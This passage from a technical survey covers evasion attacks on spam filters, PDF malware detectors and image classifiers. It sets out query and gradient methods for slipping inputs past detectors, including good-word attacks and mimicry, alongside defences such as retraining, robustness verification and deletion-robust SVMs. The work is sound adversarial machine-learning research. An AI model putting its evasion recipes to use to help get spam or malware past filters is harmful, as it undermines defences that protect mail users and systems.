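The factor is 2 because the procedure cannot stop with more than 2m changes if m would be enough. (The full proof first sets aside any changes that the two solutions share.) At least one of the m changes must lower the score by at least 1/m of the required amount. If the procedure stopped with more than 2m changes, they could be arranged into m pairs with at least one change left over. If every pair lowered the score by at least 1/m of the required amount, the pairs would be enough by themselves, and step 2 would have undone the leftover change. Some pair must therefore lower the score by less than that one change from the smaller solution,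 and step 3 would have replaced the pair with that change.

The procedure can still use more words than necessary. Suppose a message's score must fall by 6, and the available words lower it by 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The procedure may stop at the three words that lower the score by 2 each, because removing one of them leaves a reduction of only 4, and replacing two of them with a word that lowers the score by 3 leaves only 5. The two words that lower the score by 3 each would have been enough, so the spammer uses 1.5 times the minimum number of words.

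### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek ran a faster version of this procedure against a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages hand-labelled by their recipients. The filters used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features and wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer did not know the features and worked from a list of English words. Each attack was measured by the number of words added or obfuscated. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

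| Word list | Filter | Median cost in words | Highest cost | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 723 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 49 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 761 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 72 | 10,000 |

At least half of the successful runs came within 17% of the minimal cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. Using the shorter list cut the number of queries by about 90% and typically required only a few more words to evade the classifier.

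The figures exclude runs in which the spammer never found a first sign witness. These made up 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy. In this first step, the spammer could change only words in the message body, and sometimes other features had too much influence on the label. Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer could usually avoid this problem by starting from a different pair of messages.

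### Words that work in any message

Sending 261,000 test messages is a lot of work to disguise one advertisement. A spammer gets more from the same effort by finding words that help any message get past the filter. Lowd and Meek's companion study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, calculated how many such words half of the blocked spam would need to get through, using the filters' weights and, again, Hotmail data.

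A spammer who cannot query the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because many spammers were already adding them. Words common in news articles, conversation or online discussions helped, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best guesses were words much more common in ordinary English than in spam. With the best collection of English text for each filter, 112 of these words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Reuters news articles gave the best list against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where the spammer needed 735 words.

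A spammer who can query the filter can test words directly. In the simpler attack, the spammer constructs a message that the filter only just blocks, tests each dictionary word by adding it to the message, and keeps the words that get the message through. A more thorough attack finds the strongest of these words by first adding a spam-like word to the barely blocked message, so that only words that outweigh it can get the message through.

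| Attack | Words against naive Bayes | Queries | Words against maximum entropy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Whether the queries are worth making depends on how often the spammer can use the words. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable if the resulting list gets 10 million messages delivered. For a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 test messages might be too many.

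The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes but was easier to evade with queries. It relied on larger weights, and its strongest good word supplied 63% of the reduction that a typical blocked message needed, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. This agrees with the L1 formula, in which the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the largest weight. When Lowd and Meek trained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes, and they expected an even stronger penalty to reduce accuracy.

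The same words may affect other filters differently. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu added common English words to one short spam message, making 1,000 variants for each number of words added. With 100 added words, the filter SpamBayes labelled 943 variants legitimate and the other 57 unsure. CRM114 caught every variant, even with 400 added words. Wittel and Wu suggest that the added words formed sequences that CRM114 associated with spam.

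### Retraining and splitting messages

Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. In their test, the spammer added random words from a list of 1,000 good ones until a message got through, and gave up after 100 words. When the list held the strongest good words, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam and maximum entropy blocked over 99% less. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters on disguised messages, duplicating these messages to give them more weight. The retrained filters blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as before the attack.

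The spam in this test came from the same word lists as the spam used for retraining, so the result does not show how well the filters would catch spam from a new list. A spammer who can still query the filter can look for a new list, and Lowd and Meek hope that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words. They also considered having the filter give wrong answers at random, but a spammer can repeat each test and use the most frequent answer.

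Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, proposed a filter that does not need examples of the attack. It divides each message into parts and treats the message as spam if any part is spam. A form of logistic regression estimates the probability that each part is legitimate, and the filter multiplies these to get the probability for the whole message. Good words in one part cannot make up for spam in another, because if one part has a 5% chance of being legitimate and another has a 99% chance, the product is still about 5%.

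One version split each message in half. Another sorted each message's words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate groups. Jorgensen and his co-authors tested both on 36,674 messages in date order and added 500 good words to half of the spam. They set each filter's threshold so that 90% of the messages it flagged were spam.

| Filter | Spam caught without added words | Spam caught with 500 added words |
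|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Message cut into halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Words sorted into groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Only half of the spam contained added words. Naive Bayes scored no better than the 50% a filter would get by catching all the other spam and missing every message with added words.

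Cutting messages in half works only if the good words stay together. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered them through the text, three before and three after every six original words, the share of spam caught fell from 67.3% to 50.6%. Sorting by word type does not depend on position, but it also has limits. In the most severe test, the spammer knew the training data and the filter's features and added every useful good word to every spam message. The sorting filter caught 74% of this spam, but 23% of the messages it flagged were legitimate. Logistic regression caught only 6%. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes here. They did not test deliberate misspellings, which could hide the spam-like words that the sorting filter relies on.

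### Searching without learning the boundary

Lowd and Meek's attack on continuous features estimates all the weights before it looks for an evasion that changes the attack only slightly. The methods in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) search for the evasion directly and also work on many curved boundaries. They require either the malicious or the benign region to be convex, which means that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Both regions are convex for a linear classifier, and the benign region is convex for an anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere around normal traffic.

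Suppose first that the malicious region is convex and the cost is the L1 distance from the input the attacker wants to send. The inputs that cost at most C form an L1 ball, which is a diamond when there are two features. With D features, the ball has 2D corners, each of which raises or lowers a single feature by C. Every other point in the ball is a weighted average of corners, so if all the corners are malicious, the whole ball is malicious and the minimal cost is above C. If any corner is benign, it is an evading input with cost C. The attacker therefore needs at most 2D queries to determine whether any evading input costs at most C.

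The multi-line search combines this test with a binary search on C. It starts from a cost C_low that is known to be too low and a cost C_high that is known to be enough. In each round the attacker tests their geometric mean, √(C_low · C_high), and replaces one of the two bounds with it. The search stops when C_high is at most 1 + ε times C_low, where ε is the attacker's tolerance rather than an attack budget. The number of rounds is

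L = log₂ [log₂(C_high / C_low) / log₂(1 + ε)], rounded up.

With 100 features, a tolerance of 10% and initial bounds a factor of 1,024 apart, the ratio between the bounds falls to 32 after the first round, then to 5.7, 2.4, 1.54, 1.24, 1.11 and 1.06. Each round queries at most 200 corners, so the seven rounds take at most 1,400 queries.

The attacker can often use fewer queries. A round can end at the first benign corner, because that corner already shows that a cost of C is enough. The attacker can also drop every direction that was malicious at that cost, since convexity makes it malicious at all lower costs too. If the attacker cannot change a feature, the search leaves out its two directions.

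The K-step version makes better use of dropped directions. The attacker first makes K queries along a single direction, where K is √L rounded up, and then tests the other directions at the resulting lower bound. If they are all malicious, the attacker has completed K rounds of the search. If any is benign, the attacker can drop at least one direction. This reduces the worst case from about 2D · L queries to the order of L + D√L. It makes no difference in the example above, where the explicit bound for the K-step version is 1,407 queries. With a tolerance of one in a million, however, the search needs 23 rounds, and the bound falls from 4,600 queries to 2,223.

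Nelson and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least D or L queries in the worst case, whichever is larger. With D or fewer queries, the points the attacker knows to be malicious all lie in a flat slice of the space, as two points in a plane lie on a line. A benign input could then be very close to the attacker's input on either side of the slice. In the example, the worst case is therefore between 100 and 1,400 queries.

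These bounds assume a fixed classifier and an attacker who can submit any combination of feature values. Nelson and colleagues also point out that every query in the search is a variation on the input the attacker wants to send, which makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer.

### When the benign region is convex

When the benign region is the convex one, testing only the corners of the L1 ball can miss it, because the ball can touch a small benign region in the middle of a face while all its corners are malicious. Nelson and colleagues instead use a randomised method by Bertsimas and Vempala to check whether the L1 ball of radius C contains any benign input.

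1. From a known benign input, take a random walk through the benign region. Each step picks a random direction and then a random benign point along it. After about D³ steps, the position is close to a uniformly random point of the region.
2. Collect about D such points. If one of them costs at most C, stop.
3. Otherwise, cut the region with a plane through the average of the points, and keep the side that contains every input costing at most C. This very probably removes at least a third of the volume.
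4. Repeat about D times. If no cheap point has turned up by then, there is very probably none.

The total is about D · D · D³ = D⁵ queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in the number of features, but for 100 features it comes to 10 billion queries, which is hardly practical against a mail server.

Later work on optimisation reduces the number considerably. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (2017) shows that about D² membership queries, again ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to minimise a convex function over a convex set. The method uses about D queries to find each separating plane. For 100 features, D² is 10,000. *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026) proves that this is close to the best possible, even for randomised algorithms that only need to come within a constant factor of the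 optimum. The theorem covers linear objectives, and an L1 cost is linear if each feature changes in only one fixed direction, so evasion is unlikely to take far fewer queries in the worst case.

### Why straight-line distance is harder

The method for convex benign regions also works for L2 and other convex costs. When the malicious region is convex, however, changing the cost from L1 to L2 makes an enormous difference. Nelson and colleagues prove that every algorithm then needs at least

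[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. With 100 features and a tolerance of 10%, this is (1.21/0.21)⁴⁹, or about 10³⁷. Their bound for L∞ with the same tolerance works out at about 7 × 10¹⁶.

The proof starts with a classifier whose malicious region is a ball centred on the attacker's input, so the attacker must move the same distance in any direction to evade it. A second classifier has the same region with a thin cap sliced off, which shortens the distance in that direction by just over 9%. The original distance is then more than 10% above the new minimum, which is outside the attacker's tolerance. The attacker can tell the two classifiers apart only with a query inside the missing cap. Each cap extends about 25 degrees from its centre, and in 100 dimensions it takes about 10³⁷ caps of that size to cover the surface of the ball.

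This worst case gives an ordinary filter little protection. The attacker in the proof evades the classifier easily, since every direction leads to a benign input, and needs the 10³⁷ queries only to be sure that no benign input is much closer to the original. In D dimensions, a multi-line search toward the 2D corners of an L1 ball comes within a factor of about √D of the minimal L2 distance, because the largest L2 ball that fits inside an L1 ball has a radius √D times smaller. In the example, 1,400 queries find an input at most 11 times the minimal distance away, given the factor of 10 and the 10% tolerance.

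The proof also depends on the boundary being almost equally far away in every direction, so that queries elsewhere reveal nothing about where the cap is missing. A filter's boundary is not normally centred on one attacker's message. If the boundary is smooth, the attacker can use small sideways moves to find the direction in which it gets closer, then keep moving that way. In the simplest case, a linear boundary, one search per feature reveals all the weights, and these determine the shortest L2 change. On a curved boundary, the attacker may end up at a point that is only the closest in its neighbourhood, so this kind of search is not guaranteed to find the shortest change.

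### How much each answer reveals

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, ask how many queries an attacker needs to evade a classifier on many inputs at once. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and the distribution of the data, but not the training examples. After querying the classifier, the attacker must commit to a plan for changing every possible input within a fixed limit. The plan succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge could.

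The lower bound comes from counting the attacker's possible plans. With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can choose between at most 2^q plans. If each plan works against only one in a million of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker needs about 20 queries to succeed almost every time. A learning algorithm is therefore harder to attack when its decision boundary varies more from one training set to the next.

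Głuch and Urbanke study a nearest-neighbour classifier on a simple two-dimensional problem. They prove that the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of training points if the attacker wants to cause nearly all the possible errors. Each stretch of the boundary depends only on the training points around it, so queries in one place reveal little about the boundary elsewhere. They suggest that linear classifiers may be far less secure in this respect. Both examples use artificial data, and they only conjecture that the nearest-neighbour result extends to higher dimensions.

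*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a related rule for attacks on language models, under which the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the information in each reply. A label from a two-class filter carries at most one bit, but a numerical score can carry much more. A filter that also reports its score may therefore let an attacker succeed with fewer queries.

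## How are support vector machines evaded by following a gradient?

An attacker who knows a classifier's score g(x), not just its labels, can calculate which small change to an input lowers the score fastest. Biggio, Corona and colleagues built an attack on this calculation in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013). It works on curved decision boundaries of any shape, as long as the score is smooth enough to have a gradient.

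The attack relies on the gradient ∇g(x), which lists how quickly the score rises as each feature increases. The score falls fastest in the opposite direction. Starting from the malicious input x⁰, the attacker tries to solve

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ ε,

where d is a distance and ε is the attack budget. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current input and scale it to length 1.
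2. Move a fixed distance t in the opposite direction.
3. If the new input is more than ε from x⁰, project it back to the edge of the allowed region. For L2 distance, this means shortening the total change to length ε without altering its direction.
4. Repeat until a step hardly lowers the score.

The gradient-based attacker makes the score as low as possible within a limit on how much the input can change, whereas Lowd and Meek's attacker looked for the smallest change that gets the input labelled benign. The lower score helps because a defender could catch inputs that only just cross the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. It also leaves room for error if the attacker has had to estimate g from a surrogate classifier.

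### Gradients for three kernels

The gradient of a kernel SVM's score, Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b, is Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ ∇k(xᵢ, x), so the attacker only needs the gradient of the kernel. The training points xᵢ with nonzero weights are called support vectors.

| Kernel | k(xᵢ, x) | Gradient with respect to x |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x·xᵢ | xᵢ |
| Polynomial | (x·xᵢ + c)^p | p (x·xᵢ + c)^(p−1) xᵢ |
| RBF | exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) | −2γ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) (x − xᵢ) |

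For a linear kernel, the gradient of the SVM's decision function is the weight vector w everywhere, so the best direction to move the input never changes. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, measures similarity by distance, and a larger γ makes similarity fall faster with distance. With this kernel, moving against the decision function's gradient takes the input away from malicious support vectors and towards benign ones. The nearest support vectors usually have the most influence on the direction.

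Suppose an RBF classifier has a malicious support vector at (0, 0) and a benign one at (2, 0), both with weight 1, and that γ = 0.5 and b = 0.2. The attacker starts at (0.5, 0.5). The squared distances to the support vectors are 0.5 and 2.5, so the kernel values are e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.779 and e^(−1.25) ≈ 0.287. The score is 0.779 − 0.287 + 0.2 ≈ 0.69, which means malicious. Since 2γ = 1, the downhill direction is

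0.779 · (0.5, 0.5) − 0.287 · (−1.5, 0.5) ≈ (0.82, 0.25).

Scaled to length 1, this vector is (0.96, 0.29). A step of length 0.6 leads to (1.07, 0.67), where the score is 0.13. A second step of the same length, using the gradient at the new point, leads to (1.67, 0.64). The score there is −0.37, so the classifier now labels the input benign.

### Where the descent gets stuck

The same attack on the same classifier fails when it starts at (−1, 1). The downhill direction there is about (−0.35, 0.36), which leads away from both support vectors. The benign one is too far away to have much influence, so the attack mostly moves the input away from the malicious one. Five units from the malicious support vector, on the side away from the benign one, both kernel values are almost zero. The slope is only about 0.00002, and the score has levelled off at b = 0.2. The attack stops there, with the input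 still labelled malicious.

Far from all the training data, the score of any RBF classifier approaches its bias b. If b is negative, the malicious region is enclosed, and an attacker can evade the classifier just by moving an input far enough from the data. If b is positive, the benign region is enclosed, and moving an input away leads to a plateau that the classifier labels malicious. The classifier's labels far from the data are unreliable because it has seen no examples there, so an input that evades a surrogate on a plateau may not evade the target.

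Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls the path towards known benign examples. The attacker now minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n benign examples. The sum is a kernel density estimate, which is high where benign examples are common. The bandwidth h sets how far the influence of each example extends, and λ sets the strength of the pull. They call this the mimicry term, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic.

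In the failed example, suppose the attacker knows one benign input, at (2, 0), and uses squared L2 distance with bandwidth h = 10 and λ = 5. At (−1, 1), the mimicry term adds about (1.10, −0.37) to the downhill direction, which becomes (0.76, −0.01), so the path now heads towards the benign side. The mimicry term has this effect so far from the benign input only because h is large. With a small h, the density estimate would be flat here too.

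Mimicry usually requires more changes, because the path no longer follows the steepest descent of g. Biggio and colleagues point out in their 2014 security evaluation of SVMs that mimicry can also steer the attacker away from evading inputs far from any benign data. This matters most when the budget is small.

### Features that change in whole steps

Many features are counts or yes-or-no values, so a short step along the gradient leads to an input that cannot exist. In the 2014 evaluation, the attacker instead changes the feature with the largest gradient in absolute value, provided that the change is allowed and lowers the objective. This takes fewer evaluations than calculating the score for every allowed change of one feature at each step.

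Suppose the gradient for three keyword counts is (0.8, −0.5, −0.3) and the attacker can only add keywords. The first count has the steepest slope, but the attacker would have to reduce it to lower the score. The best option is therefore to add one occurrence of the second keyword. The attacker must then check the new score, because the gradient describes only very small changes. On a curved surface, a whole step can cross a dip and end up higher than it started. If that happens, the attacker tries the next feature.

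### Handwritten digits and malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first illustrated the attack on an image of a handwritten 3, using a linear SVM that distinguished 3s from 7s. They trained the SVM on 100 images of 784 pixels each. The attack changed the grey levels by 10 per step and could change them by up to 5,000 in total, equivalent to turning about 20 pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the SVM soon labelled the image a 7, although it barely resembled one. With mimicry (λ = 10), the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

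The main experiment concerned PDF files, which can carry malicious scripts or programs. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file, capping each count at 100. Adding objects to a PDF is easy, but removing them can corrupt the file, so the attacker could only increase the counts. The experiment varied the maximum number of added keywords from 0 to 50.

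The researchers trained and tested a linear SVM, an RBF SVM and a neural network with one hidden layer on 500 malicious and 500 benign files, split at random five times into equal training and test sets. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files, then measured how many malicious files it missed as the budget grew. The results below are for an attacker who knew the detector's parameters.

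| Detector | Attack on the score alone | Effect of adding mimicry (λ = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Almost always succeeded with 5 to 10 added keywords | Fewer files evaded detection |
| RBF SVM | Succeeded less easily than against the linear SVM | Many more files evaded detection when γ = 1 |
| Neural network | Stalled after a few steps for most files | The largest gain of the three |

Changing the penalty parameter C did not affect how easily the attack evaded the linear SVM. The gradient was the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the strongest benign weight, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the maximum. The dual-norm formula for L1 distance gives the same choice when counts can only increase.

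The neural network's score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so the first attack often had no slope to follow. This made the network look like the safest detector when judged by that attack alone. Adding mimicry improved the results, which means the first attack had missed evading files within the budget.

Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who didn't know the detector's parameters. This attacker collected 100 files, labelled them by querying the detector, and trained a surrogate detector of the same type. Without mimicry, the attack succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge of the detector. Mimicry again helped against the neural network, but they report no significant improvement against the RBF SVM in this setting.

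The surrogate attacker still had considerable advantages, because it knew the features and the learning algorithm, and its 100 files came from the same collection as the detector's training data. The results therefore show that keeping a detector's parameters secret gives little protection, but they provide less evidence about an attacker who also has to guess the features.

The 2014 evaluation recommends that classifiers enclose the benign class tightly, so that an attacker has to imitate benign files closely. A malicious PDF must still contain a working exploit, which limits how closely it can imitate them. However, a tighter boundary may wrongly flag more benign files.

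### Narrow kernels can hide the way down

In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) studied how the attack's success depends on γ. In a two-feature example, they trained one RBF SVM with γ = 100 and another with γ = 10,000, and both classified every test point correctly. Gradient descent took two chosen inputs across the boundary of the first SVM. Against the second, the same inputs moved away from the boundary or needed many more steps.

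The value of γ can reverse the direction of the attack. For example, suppose the attacker's input is at 0 on a line, with a malicious support vector at 1 and a benign one at 2, both equally weighted. The malicious support vector pushes the input left with a strength proportional to e^(−γ), and the benign one pulls it right with a strength proportional to 2e^(−4γ). These cancel when γ = (ln 2)/3 ≈ 0.23. If γ is smaller, the input moves right, past the malicious support vector and towards the benign one, but if γ is larger, it moves left and never reaches the boundary.

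Han and Rubinstein then attacked SVMs trained on two collections of handwritten digits and one of spam, allowing at most 30 steps per input. In every two-class test, a small decrease in γ within some range sharply increased the attack's success rate. They concluded that a well-chosen narrow kernel can make an SVM more robust to gradient descent without reducing its accuracy. They also found that the attack was more likely to fail when support vectors of opposite classes were far apart, and proposed a measure of this separation to predict vulnerability before running any attack.

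However, these results concern one attack method, and a weak gradient doesn't mean the boundary is far away. An attacker who has a benign example can still find the boundary with a binary search like Lowd and Meek's. The mimicry term also gives the attacker a direction to move in where g is flat.

Han and Rubinstein found a better attack for classifiers with more than two classes. Ordinary gradient descent lowers the score of the current class, but it may lower the runner-up's score just as much, so that the label never changes. They instead follow the gradient of the ratio between the two scores. This doesn't work with two classes, because one score is the negative of the other, so the ratio is constant.

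### Recent tests of kernel classifiers

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared kernel classifiers with neural networks under stronger gradient attacks. One attack used a fixed number of steps, and another adjusted its step size during the attack. They reported the result from whichever attack left the lower accuracy. Besides SVMs, they tested kernel logistic regression and kernel ridge regression, which use the same form of score but measure training errors differently.

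On most of the image collections, the kernel classifiers lost accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained networks as the attack budget grew. The difference reached 40 percentage points in some tests with many classes and 70 points in some with two. Accuracy also depended on the type of kernel classifier. These are the accuracies on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, when the attack could change every pixel by up to 40/255 of its range.

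| Classifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Kernel logistic regression, RBF kernel | 73.4% |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on attacked images | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, trained on attacked images | 20.1% |
| SVM, RBF kernel | 16.2% |
| Kernel ridge regression, RBF kernel | 12.5% |

However, kernel logistic regression was less accurate on unchanged images than almost all the other models. The advantage of kernel classifiers was also smaller on CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs. In four of five two-class tests there, they beat fully connected networks by at most 4 points, while LeNet performed about as well as the kernel classifiers under L2 attacks and better under L∞ attacks.

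Because a stalled attack can make a classifier look robust, Yadav and colleagues repeated their tests with an attack that uses only scores. It moves all the features up or down at random by a small amount α, compares the loss on either side, and estimates the slope as

[L(x + αΔ) − L(x − αΔ)] / (2α) · Δ,

where each entry of Δ is +1 or −1 and L is the classifier's loss on the correct label. Averaging over many random choices of Δ gives a usable direction even when the computed gradient is misleading. This attack found no hidden weakness in the standard kernel classifiers. But it did reduce the accuracy of some approximate versions, built from random features for the Laplacian kernel, well below what the gradient attacks had suggested.

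The check does not rule out plateaus, because an estimate based on small changes is also close to zero where the score is flat. This matters because Yadav and colleagues, like Han and Rubinstein, measured higher robustness with narrower kernels. They acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel classifiers, but consider this unlikely because kernel scores should be smooth.

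They also estimated how far individual images were from the boundary by repeating the attack with different budgets. Across 388 clothing images, the median change required was larger for kernel logistic regression than for either network trained on attacked images. These estimates are upper limits on the robustness radius.

### Proving that no small change works

Verification avoids the problem of failed attacks by calculating a range that contains every score an attacker could produce within the budget. If the whole range has the same sign, no allowed change can flip the label. In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, Ranzato and Zanella (2019) introduced what they believed was the first such method for SVMs and implemented it in a program called SAVer.

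The simplest version uses interval arithmetic. For an L∞ budget ε, each feature can lie anywhere between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, and the program uses these intervals to compute bounds on the score. For a two-class linear SVM, the bounds are exact. In the earlier linear example, where w = (3, −1, 0.5) and the score is 3, a budget of 0.5 gives scores from 0.75 to 5.25, so no change within it evades the classifier. A budget of 0.7 gives scores from −0.15 to 6.15, and an input within that budget scores −0.15 and evades the classifier.

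With curved kernels, interval arithmetic can give ranges that are much too wide because it treats each occurrence of a feature as if it could vary separately. For a feature x between −1 and 1, it puts x − x between −2 and 2, although the answer is always 0. SAVer therefore also writes each quantity as a central value plus a multiple of each feature's change, so that x − x cancels correctly. One extra term covers the accumulated error from approximating the curved parts.

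Ranzato and Zanella illustrate the difference with a polynomial kernel of degree 2 and four support vectors. For the input (5, 1) and a budget of 1, interval arithmetic puts the score between −9.23 and 12.74, which proves nothing. The second method gives

1.635 − 0.681e₁ + 0.001e₂ + 0.753eᵣ,

where e₁ and e₂ stand for the changes in the two features, eᵣ for the accumulated error, and each lies between −1 and 1. The score is therefore between 0.20 and 3.07, and the label cannot change. Neither method is always tighter, so SAVer calculates both ranges and uses their overlap.

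SAVer proved an RBF SVM robust on all of the first 100 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for changes of up to 0.03 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. It proved a polynomial SVM of degree 9 robust on 96.7%. DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks, proved robustness on about 80% of images for a network trained on attacked images and 10% for an ordinary one. These percentages depend on the verifier's precision as well as the classifier's robustness, so they do not show that the networks were vulnerable on the remaining images.

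SVMs that distinguish more than two classes usually have a separate classifier for each pair of classes and choose the class with the most votes. Verification then loses precision even if it is exact for each pair. One change to the input might take a vote from the winning class and another might give a vote to a rival, even if no single change can do both. Because SAVer analyses the pairs separately, it has to assume that both can happen at once.

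Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, found tighter bounds for two-class SVMs. They rewrite the SVM as a small neural network, which for an RBF kernel first squares the differences from each support vector, then takes exponentials and adds them up. The method allows mismatches between these stages but penalises them by adjustable amounts called multipliers. The resulting minimum never exceeds the true minimum score, whatever the multipliers are. The program adjusts the multipliers to raise this lower bound, and can stop as soon as the bound has the sign needed for a proof.

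They compared this method with SAVer on four pairs of classes from MNIST and a set of clothing images, using up to 100 test images for each pair. The two methods gave the same results for linear kernels, and the newer method did as well or slightly better for polynomial ones. For RBF kernels, the newer method proved robustness for significantly more images, though it was no faster.

Verification has so far covered smaller changes than those made by the attacks on kernel logistic regression. SAVer's 100% result is for a budget of 0.03, which is less than 8/255, while the 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST is for 40/255. Yadav and colleagues offer no proof for the 73.4% figure, so a better attack could still lower it.

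## How can linear and kernel classifiers be trained to resist evasion?

A linear classifier is easy to evade when a few features carry most of its score, because the attacker only has to change those few. A learner can prevent this by measuring each training example's loss after the attacker's most harmful change instead of before it. Support vector machines suit this approach because their loss is simple enough that the worst change often has a formula. For an example with label y (+1 or −1), the SVM's hinge loss is

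max(0, 1 − y·g(x)),

which is zero once the example is on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size. Training minimises the sum of these losses plus a penalty on large weights.

### Preparing for deleted features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, consider an attacker who can set K features of each input to zero. A spammer does this by dropping words that the filter has learned to recognise. The same model covers accidents, such as camera pixels that stop working.

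Feature j contributes cⱼ = y·wⱼ·xⱼ towards the correct label. The attacker does the most harm by deleting the K features with the largest contributions, so the worst-case loss is

max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + s), where s is the sum of the K largest cⱼ.

Suppose every spam message contains one word three times and three other words once each, while legitimate mail contains none of the four. The spammer can remove one word completely. An ordinary SVM puts most of its weight on the frequent word, whereas an SVM trained to withstand the removal of any one word (K = 1) makes all four contribute equally.

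| | Ordinary SVM | SVM trained for one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the frequent word | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Weight of each other word | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Constant b | −1 | −1 |
| Score of a spam message | 1 | 1.67 |
| Score after the worst deletion | −0.5 | 1 |
| L2 distance from spam to the boundary | 1.73 | 1.42 |

Deleting the frequent word gets the message past the ordinary SVM, but no single deletion gets it past the other SVM. The last row shows that this protection is specific to deletion. An attacker who can change all the counts slightly needs a smaller change to cross the second SVM's boundary than to cross the ordinary SVM's.

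Finding these weights looks difficult, because the learner has to minimise a loss that itself contains a maximum over all possible deletions. Globerson and Roweis remove the inner maximum with linear programming duality, which replaces a maximisation by a minimisation with the same value. In this case,

s = minimum over z of [K·z + Σⱼ max(0, cⱼ − z)].

If the contributions are 5, 3 and 1 and K = 2, the two largest add up to 8. Setting z = 3 also gives 2·3 + 2 = 8, while z = 0 and z = 4 both give 9. The learner can now choose z together with the weights, so the task becomes a single quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum.

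The program is large because it needs a variable for every feature of every example. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, that is about a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for an ordinary SVM. A chapter by Globerson, Teo and others in *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008) gives a faster method. At each step, it deletes the K most harmful features from every example, given the current weights, and computes the slope of the resulting loss. Each slope defines a plane that lies below the true loss surface, and the method chooses the next weights that are best under all the planes so far. The time per step is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features, and the method needed at most a few hundred steps.

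Globerson and Roweis tested their classifier on 12 pairs of handwritten digits that an SVM often confuses, with 50 training images per digit. As they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in each test image, its error rose more slowly than an ordinary SVM's. On a public collection of 4,601 emails, their filter beat the SVM even when they deleted nothing, perhaps because an SVM trained on so few messages overfits. On one author's own mail, their filter beat the SVM when they deleted up to 20 words. With more words deleted, neither filter did better than always choosing the more common class.

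These tests deleted features at random, which is much milder than the attack the classifier was trained for. For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 deleted pixels, training with K = 25 worked best. K was chosen using held-out examples with the same number of deletions as the test set, which helped the classifier by tuning it to the amount of damage in the test.

### Features of different value and other kinds of change

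Some features are harder to remove than others, or more damaging to lose. In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, Dekel and Shamir (2008) give each feature a value and let the attacker remove any set whose total value is at most N. They also cap the size of every weight, whereas Globerson and Roweis penalise the sum of squared weights.

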